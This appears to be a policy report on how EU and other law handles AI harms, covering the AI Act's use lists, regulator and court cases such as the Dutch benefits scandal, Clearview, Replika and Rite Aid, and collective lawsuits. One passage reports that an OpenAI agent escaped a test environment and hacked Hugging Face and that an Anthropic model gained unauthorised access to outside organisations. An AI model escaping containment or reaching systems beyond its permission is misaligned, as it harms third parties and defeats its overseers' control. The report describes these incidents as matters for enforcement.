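| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Yes | Only if it amounts to banned manipulation | Perhaps, if the chatbot runs on one of the largest models |
| Emotion inferred from typed words | Yes, unless the company keeps only averages | Only in some settings, such as staff evaluation | Seldom |
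| A secret slant on a policy | Only if the assistant uses what it knows of the user | Only if it concerns a vote | Yes, for the largest models |
| Choosing which bank branches to close | No | No | No |

Persuasion fits best, because a provider can measure how far its model moves opinions, much as in the experiment, and better models may well be more persuasive. But the provider carries out the assessment itself, which is reasonable when the danger comes from outsiders who misuse the model, but less so when the provider wants to influence people.

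Models used for nudification can fall far below the threshold. Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image model that runs on a home computer, took about 150,000 chip-hours to train. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, that would be under 2 × 10^23 calculations, or roughly a sixtieth of the threshold. Fake nudes also don't meet the definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. The bank's model may fall even further below the threshold, since it may be little more than a spreadsheet.

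Lowering the threshold would cover more image models, but also a great many harmless ones. Capability is a good trigger for rules about things that only powerful models can do, but most of the harms in the table require very little capability and many users.

### The case for keeping lists

When the law lists high-risk uses, a company that makes a spelling checker knows before launch that it has no high-risk duties. A precise list also makes heavy penalties fairer. Few people would want to fine a company 7% of its turnover for breaking a rule whose meaning became clear only afterwards.

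Lists can also change. The Commission can add some uses to Annex III by itself, and legislators published two new bans less than seven months after the Grok scandal. Other laws applied in the meantime, as the investigations into X show. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. Defenders of lists can fairly point out that the nine websites would probably still be online under any other trigger, because their operators already know what the law covers.

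This defence is strongest where the harm is visible and people agree about it. It is weaker for the man with the companion chatbot or the customers whose postcode is treated as a sign of desperation, because a scandal is unlikely to draw attention to them. Even when the list does change, the delay is a problem, as it was for the girls in Almendralejo, who waited 38 months for a ban on the tool.

Lawmakers could reduce the delay by listing results as well as uses, as they did with the two bans, but this works only if inspectors can recognise the result. An inspector can enter 1,000 requests into an image generator in an afternoon and count the forbidden pictures. But emotional dependence or a political slant does not show up in any single reply, and detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations took 3,160 people and eight weeks.

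## What regulators and courts have reached so far

The AI Act's newest bans are only days old, and most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so evidence about what enforcement can achieve comes mainly from older laws. The cases below differ in which law the authority used, how long the case took, whether the result stood, and whether anyone addressed the harm to a group or only the handling of data.

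### The Dutch benefits cases

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back, often because of small paperwork mistakes. It demanded tens of thousands of euros from some families. A risk model helped choose which applications to check, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

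The Dutch data protection authority began investigating in 2019 and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. It found that the tax authority had kept records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people when it should have deleted them, and had used nationality both in the risk model and to look for organised fraud. In April 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist of more than 270,000 people.

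The GDPR requires processing to be fair, and the regulator treated discrimination by nationality as a breach of that duty. The first fine therefore covered the model's treatment of a group as well as the records behind it. But both fines only moved money from one part of the state to another. The parents' compensation, usually at least €30,000, came from a separate scheme that politicians created under public pressure. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, almost a year before the first fine.

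Another Dutch case dealt more directly with predictions about places. The government's SyRI system combined data from several agencies to flag addresses for possible benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and a trade union joined them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The judges also noted the risk of bias in using it only in "problem" districts. The government did not appeal, so the ruling protected every resident, including those whom SyRI had never flagged. However, the convention binds governments, so residents could not have used it in the same way against a bank.

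A third case involved no data on nationality. The Dutch student grants agency chose whom to check for fraud partly by type of education, age and how far students lived from their parents. As a result, it checked students with a migration background more often. Auditors could measure the effect because the national statistics office supplied aggregate figures on students' origins. In November 2024 the data protection authority called the method discriminatory, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

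The AI Act would now treat some, but not all, of these systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the original draft of Annex III left out systems that tax authorities use to detect fraud, although courts and regulators had already dealt with such systems. The final list covers decisions about public benefits but largely leaves out ordinary tax checks.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

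Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a facial recognition service for the police. Privacy groups filed complaints in several European countries in May 2021. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in September 2024.

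These penalties total almost €96 million, and by late 2025 Clearview had paid little or none of it. The company has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back.

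American claimants had more success because they could sue Clearview in its home country. In 2022 the company settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. A separate class action ended in 2025 with a settlement that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford to pay cash.

Data protection law already applied to Clearview, since a photograph of a face is personal data, and the regulators agreed on that. The AI Act has also banned building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping since February 2025, but this second ban will not make it easier to collect a fine from the company in New York.

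### Italy's actions against OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly and gave people a way to object to it. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. The Garante said OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for training, informed users poorly, had weak age checks and failed to report a data breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

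The temporary order achieved more than the fine. It changed the product for all its users within weeks, while the fine took 21 months to impose and stood for another 15. This is only one case, but it suggests that an early order can matter more than a large penalty.

The case against Replika, a companion chatbot, shows that a regulator's findings can differ from the concerns that led it to act. When the Garante blocked Replika's use of Italian users' data in February 2023, it cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis to process data, informing users badly and failing to check their ages.

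The Garante has sometimes used the GDPR to regulate the quality of automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Garante fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not verifying that their automated systems managed riders accurately, although the GDPR's article on automated decisions does not explicitly require this. Such a check benefits every rider, including those who never complain. Hungary's regulator acted against a bank that used AI to detect the emotions of customers who phoned its help centre. The insurer that scores callers for depression would risk similar action.

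### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a 1914 law that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need to show that a company broke a privacy statute. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures. The company had to destroy the photos and the models it had trained on them. The next year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

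Those orders dealt with how the companies got their data, but the Rite Aid case also dealt with the model's output. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops until 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and the models.

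The order against Rite Aid is one of the clearest examples of a regulator treating a pattern of errors across a group as a harm in itself. A customer who was wrongly stopped could not have known that shops in other areas raised fewer false alarms. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system, and it did not compensate the customers.

The FTC's approach also depends on who leads the agency. In 2024 it banned Rytr, which sold a general writing assistant, from offering a feature that could produce unlimited fake customer reviews. It did not need a list of high-risk uses to do so. A year later, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside.

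| Case | Law that did the work | What the authority dealt with | How long it took | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | GDPR | Discrimination by nationality, and unlawful records | About two and a half years from investigation to first fine | Yes, but compensation came from elsewhere |
| SyRI | European Convention on Human Rights | The whole system | About two years from lawsuit to judgment | Yes |
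| Clearview AI | GDPR | Data handling | 9 to 40 months from the first complaints to the EU fines | The fines stand, but remain largely uncollected |
| OpenAI | GDPR | Data handling | 21 months from temporary order to fine | No, a court annulled the fine |
| Replika | GDPR | Data handling, though risks to vulnerable users prompted the case | 26 months from temporary order to fine | No reported reversal |
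| Everalbum | US consumer protection law | Data handling, and the models trained on the data | Almost four years from the first use of facial recognition to the settlement | Yes |
| Rite Aid | US consumer protection law | False alerts that fell more heavily on some communities | Over three years after the use ended | Yes, until the chain closed in 2025 |

The GDPR decisions mostly deal with data handling. Austrian Post's group statistics, for example, became a problem only when the company attached them to named people. In the RealPage case, competition law could deal with the effect on tenants because that law did not depend on whose data the software used.

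### What authorities have done under the AI Act

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety.

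The office can also test models, order companies to reduce risks, take models off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the European Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with providers, with formal powers available if those discussions are not enough. It has not announced a fine.

Two incidents last summer may show how far the rules extend. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the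 Commission had asked for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, a model under test could harm an organisation before the Act's safety duties applied. This gap would depend on when the harm happens, unlike the one that affects groups. The companies could still face claims under other laws, including computer misuse and negligence.

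National authorities have done less. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). This year's best-known European investigation of an AI product, into Grok, began under the Digital Services Act.

An Italian case from May is more relevant to group predictions. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, made a plug-in that reads employees' messages on Slack and Microsoft Teams and estimates their stress. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reports that the Garante cited both the GDPR and the AI Act in warning the company about passing on aggregated stress reports, but did not fine it.

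The warning shows that a company cannot always escape scrutiny by reporting only averages. The plug-in had to analyse individual employees' messages first, and a report on a team of four may reveal a lot about each member. The AI Act part of the warning could be harder to defend if it relies on the ban on emotion recognition at work, because the Commission does not count the words of a message as biometric data. The Garante could act only because Myndoor started with personal data. An employer that bought stress averages for whole towns to decide where to open an office would be much safer legally.

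### Which authorities are ready

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that supervise AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list named contact points in only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had appointed both required types of authority by 17 June. Another 12 had done part of the work or had a proposal, and six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, had appointed no authority. The laws in Germany and Poland were still going through parliament.

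Denmark, whose law took effect in August 2025, is on the institute's list of nine countries but may not be fully ready. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The most likely explanation is that the Danish law covered the bans but not the transparency rules that had just started. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* divides responsibility for the bans among the digital agency, the data protection authority and the courts administration, so a Dane with a complaint about a banned practice has to work out which of the three handles it.

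The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and press reports in September put the AI safety unit at about 40. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. Forty people may be enough to question a few large developers, but they could not also look for unfair predictions in thousands of shops, banks and insurers, which is mostly the job of national authorities.

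Every country has at least named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies can demand the documents that the Act requires for systems in Annex III, but most of those documents do not have to exist until December 2027.

### Who can sue

The GDPR lets people go to court themselves without waiting for a regulator, and several EU rules let an organisation act for them.

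| Route | Who can act | Does each person have to agree? | Can it lead to compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 80(1) GDPR | A non-profit body that the data subject chooses | Yes | Yes, if national law allows |
| Article 80(2) GDPR | A non-profit body, if national law allows | No | No |
| Representative Actions Directive, injunctions | An organisation that a country has approved | No | No |
| Representative Actions Directive, redress | An approved organisation | People opt in or opt out, depending on the country | Yes |

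Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has let approved consumer organisations sue businesses on consumers' behalf for infringing any of the EU laws on its list, which includes the GDPR. Article 110 of the AI Act adds that Act to the list, so an organisation could sue a company that used a banned form of manipulation on its customers. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so organisations cannot sue over them.

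The directive defines a consumer as somebody acting outside their trade or profession. The blog Transformative Private Law points out that this leaves out workers scored by an employer, students ranked by a university and welfare recipients flagged for fraud. The parents in the Dutch childcare scandal would have had difficulty using the directive, although they suffered one of the worst algorithmic harms in Europe. Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives a specific right to complain about general-purpose models only to companies that build on them, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The AI Office has opened other reporting tools, but submitting a tip does not give a person a legal claim.

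### The Meta judgment

Case C-319/20 settled whether a consumer group can sue under the GDPR without a request from a specific user. In 2012, Facebook's App Center offered free games. By clicking to play, users let the game's maker collect their data and post on their behalf. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued without naming any user who had asked it to, and Meta argued that the GDPR did not allow this.

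The CJEU held in April 2022 that national law can let a consumer association sue without a mandate. The association doesn't have to show that the company violated a particular person's rights, only that the processing could affect the rights of identified or identifiable people, and it may describe them as a category or group. After a second reference to the CJEU, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the federation in March 2025, more than 12 years after the games appeared.

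The judgment gives associations a good way to challenge how a company profiles its customers, even if no customer knows about the profiling. But the association was trying to stop a practice, and its success did not entitle Facebook's users to money. The GDPR also still covers only data about identifiable people, so an association could challenge the insurer's scoring of callers, but not the bank's district averages if they identify nobody.

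### Why an injunction can protect people whom compensation misses

An injunction orders a company to stop doing something, so a court can grant one based on the company's conduct. To award compensation, the court must know whom the company harmed, how, and by how much.

Suppose a gambling site uses a model to label 50,000 visitors as "susceptible" and offers them free bets. It ties each label to a browser and deletes it after 30 days. A consumer association finds out a year later and proves that the practice is unlawful. The court can forbid the labels and the offers, which protects future visitors and anyone who would have received another offer. The association need not prove that anyone lost money.

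Suppose one visitor wants to recover the €400 she lost. She has to show that the site labelled her, that the label led to the offer and that the offer led her to bet. The site has deleted the labels, and she never saw hers. If she cannot prove that the site labelled her, she probably gets nothing, however strong the case against the site is. Another visitor may have received the offer and ignored it.

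Some inferred groups are easier to compensate. The ticket seller has a record of each sale, so if the surcharge broke the law, a court could order a 30-cent refund for every buyer who paid it. The difficulty depends partly on what the company records. Courts could reduce it by ordering companies to preserve labels and logs as soon as a case begins, though here the gambling site would already have deleted the evidence. Requiring companies to keep such logs for years would help claimants, but it would also create a lasting record of who is susceptible to gambling.

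### Ten million Dutch internet users

In 2020, The Privacy Collective, a foundation, sued Oracle and Salesforce in the Netherlands, seeking damages for about 10 million people. The case tests whether compensation can work at that scale. The foundation alleges that, without valid consent, the companies used cookies to build profiles of internet users and made the profiles available in automated auctions for advertising space.

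Dutch law lets a foundation bring such a case for everyone in a defined group, and residents who do not want to take part must opt out. The foundation must still show that it represents the group. About 75,000 people had clicked a button on its website to support the claim, but the Amsterdam District Court ruled in December 2021 that these clicks were not enough and refused to hear the case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2024, accepting the clicks together with backing from civil society organisations. It was also willing to consider damages for loss of privacy on a mass scale if the court could later divide people into categories.

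The appeal ruling let the claim continue but did not decide that anyone should be paid. Six years after the foundation sued, no court has awarded damages in the case. The claim also leaves out people in other countries whom the companies may have profiled in the same way.

A more fundamental dispute is whether such a claim fits the GDPR. According to the analysis on Transformative Private Law, Article 80 prohibits compensation claims without a mandate from the people concerned. On that reading, a claim on behalf of 10 million people who have not asked to join looks doubtful. The foundation can reply that the Dutch opt-out system still gives people a choice, only later. The CJEU's ruling in the Meta case does not settle this, because the consumer federation did not ask for damages.

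The people in the Dutch claim are also easier to define than most inferred groups, because they know that they used the internet in the Netherlands during the relevant years. People do not know when one of the profiles has placed them in a category such as "likely to default".

### Proposals for inferred groups and the fear of abusive lawsuits

The post on Transformative Private Law proposes three changes that countries could make when they apply the directive:

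- include everyone affected unless they opt out;
- accept digital or anonymous support, such as clicks, as evidence that an organisation represents people;
- divide claimants into categories, including by degree of non-financial harm, so that damages are easier to distribute without treating everyone's loss as identical.

A fuller version of the proposal, also from 2026, would give approved organisations a right to act for groups affected by high-risk AI, at least to obtain injunctions and changes to a system. Regulators could prioritise complaints from bodies that defend groups. Trade unions and civil rights organisations could sue on behalf of people who are not consumers, such as workers and benefit claimants.

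Categories would make compensation cheaper to distribute, because a court would not have to assess 50,000 visitors one by one. It might award €20 to everyone who received an unlawful offer and €200 to those who then placed a bet. But it would still need to know who belongs in each category. Under an opt-out rule, a person can be included in the case without her knowledge, but she still cannot be paid unless someone finds her.

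Businesses worry that easier lawsuits will invite abuse, and the directive mentions the risk of litigation that unjustifiably hinders companies. Supporters reply that the European system is very different from the American one. Only approved organisations can bring actions under the directive, courts do not award punitive damages under it, and the losing side normally pays the winner's costs. Supporters also point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In the United States, the company agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion for about 500,000 cars. The scandal affected over 8.5 million vehicles in Europe, where the main German and British settlements totalled about €1 billion.

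The Volkswagen comparison shows that European claimants may get too little, but it is less useful for judging whether a weak claim can force a company to settle. At €500 each, a claim on behalf of 10 million people would be worth €5 billion. A company with a 95% chance of winning might still pay many millions to avoid that risk. Pressure to settle weak claims is therefore a greater concern with opt-out claims for damages than with injunctions. Countries could start by letting more organisations seek injunctions, since an association gains no large payout from a weak case.

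None of these proposals would by itself give the residents who lost their bank branches a claim, and a better way to sue helps only when the company has broken a rule.

### Reading the silence

A harm with no published decisions may still be common, and existing law may still cover it. An authority can only publish a decision about conduct that some law covers, so harms outside every law will not appear in the record even if they are common. A covered harm can also be missing because nobody has noticed it or because the country has no authority to receive a complaint.

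Published decisions alone do not show whether the law has a gap or the authority lacks staff. An authority that receives 1,000 complaints about AI in a year might publish ten decisions. If it rejected 600 complaints because no law applied, the case for new legislation would be strong. If it rejected ten for that reason and left 900 in a queue, it would need more staff. Authorities could provide much better evidence by publishing how many complaints they reject as outside the law and what those complaints were about, though the figures would still miss people who never learned that a prediction had affected them.

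Clearview is the clearest case here for better enforcement. Several regulators found violations, and the remaining problem is collecting the fines and stopping the company. The childcare scandal also supports better enforcement, because the GDPR and the ban on discrimination already covered the use of nationality, but the regulator acted only after the harm was public. Rite Aid shows that a broad existing law can deal with harm to a group if the authority is willing to use it that way.

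The Replika case is a better argument for new law. The regulator acted early and imposed a fine, but its findings did not cover the emotional dependence that users might develop. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would also support new law if courts agreed that the AI Act exempts harm during testing. So do the limits of the directive, which protects only consumers and would still exclude welfare recipients if consumer organisations had more staff.

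No case has addressed the strongest candidate for new law, the bank that uses anonymous averages to choose which branches to close. The nearest equivalent is SyRI, where the claimants could rely on human rights law because the government ran the system. A challenge to a similar private system would be the most useful test, even if the claimants lost, because the court would have to say which rule was missing.
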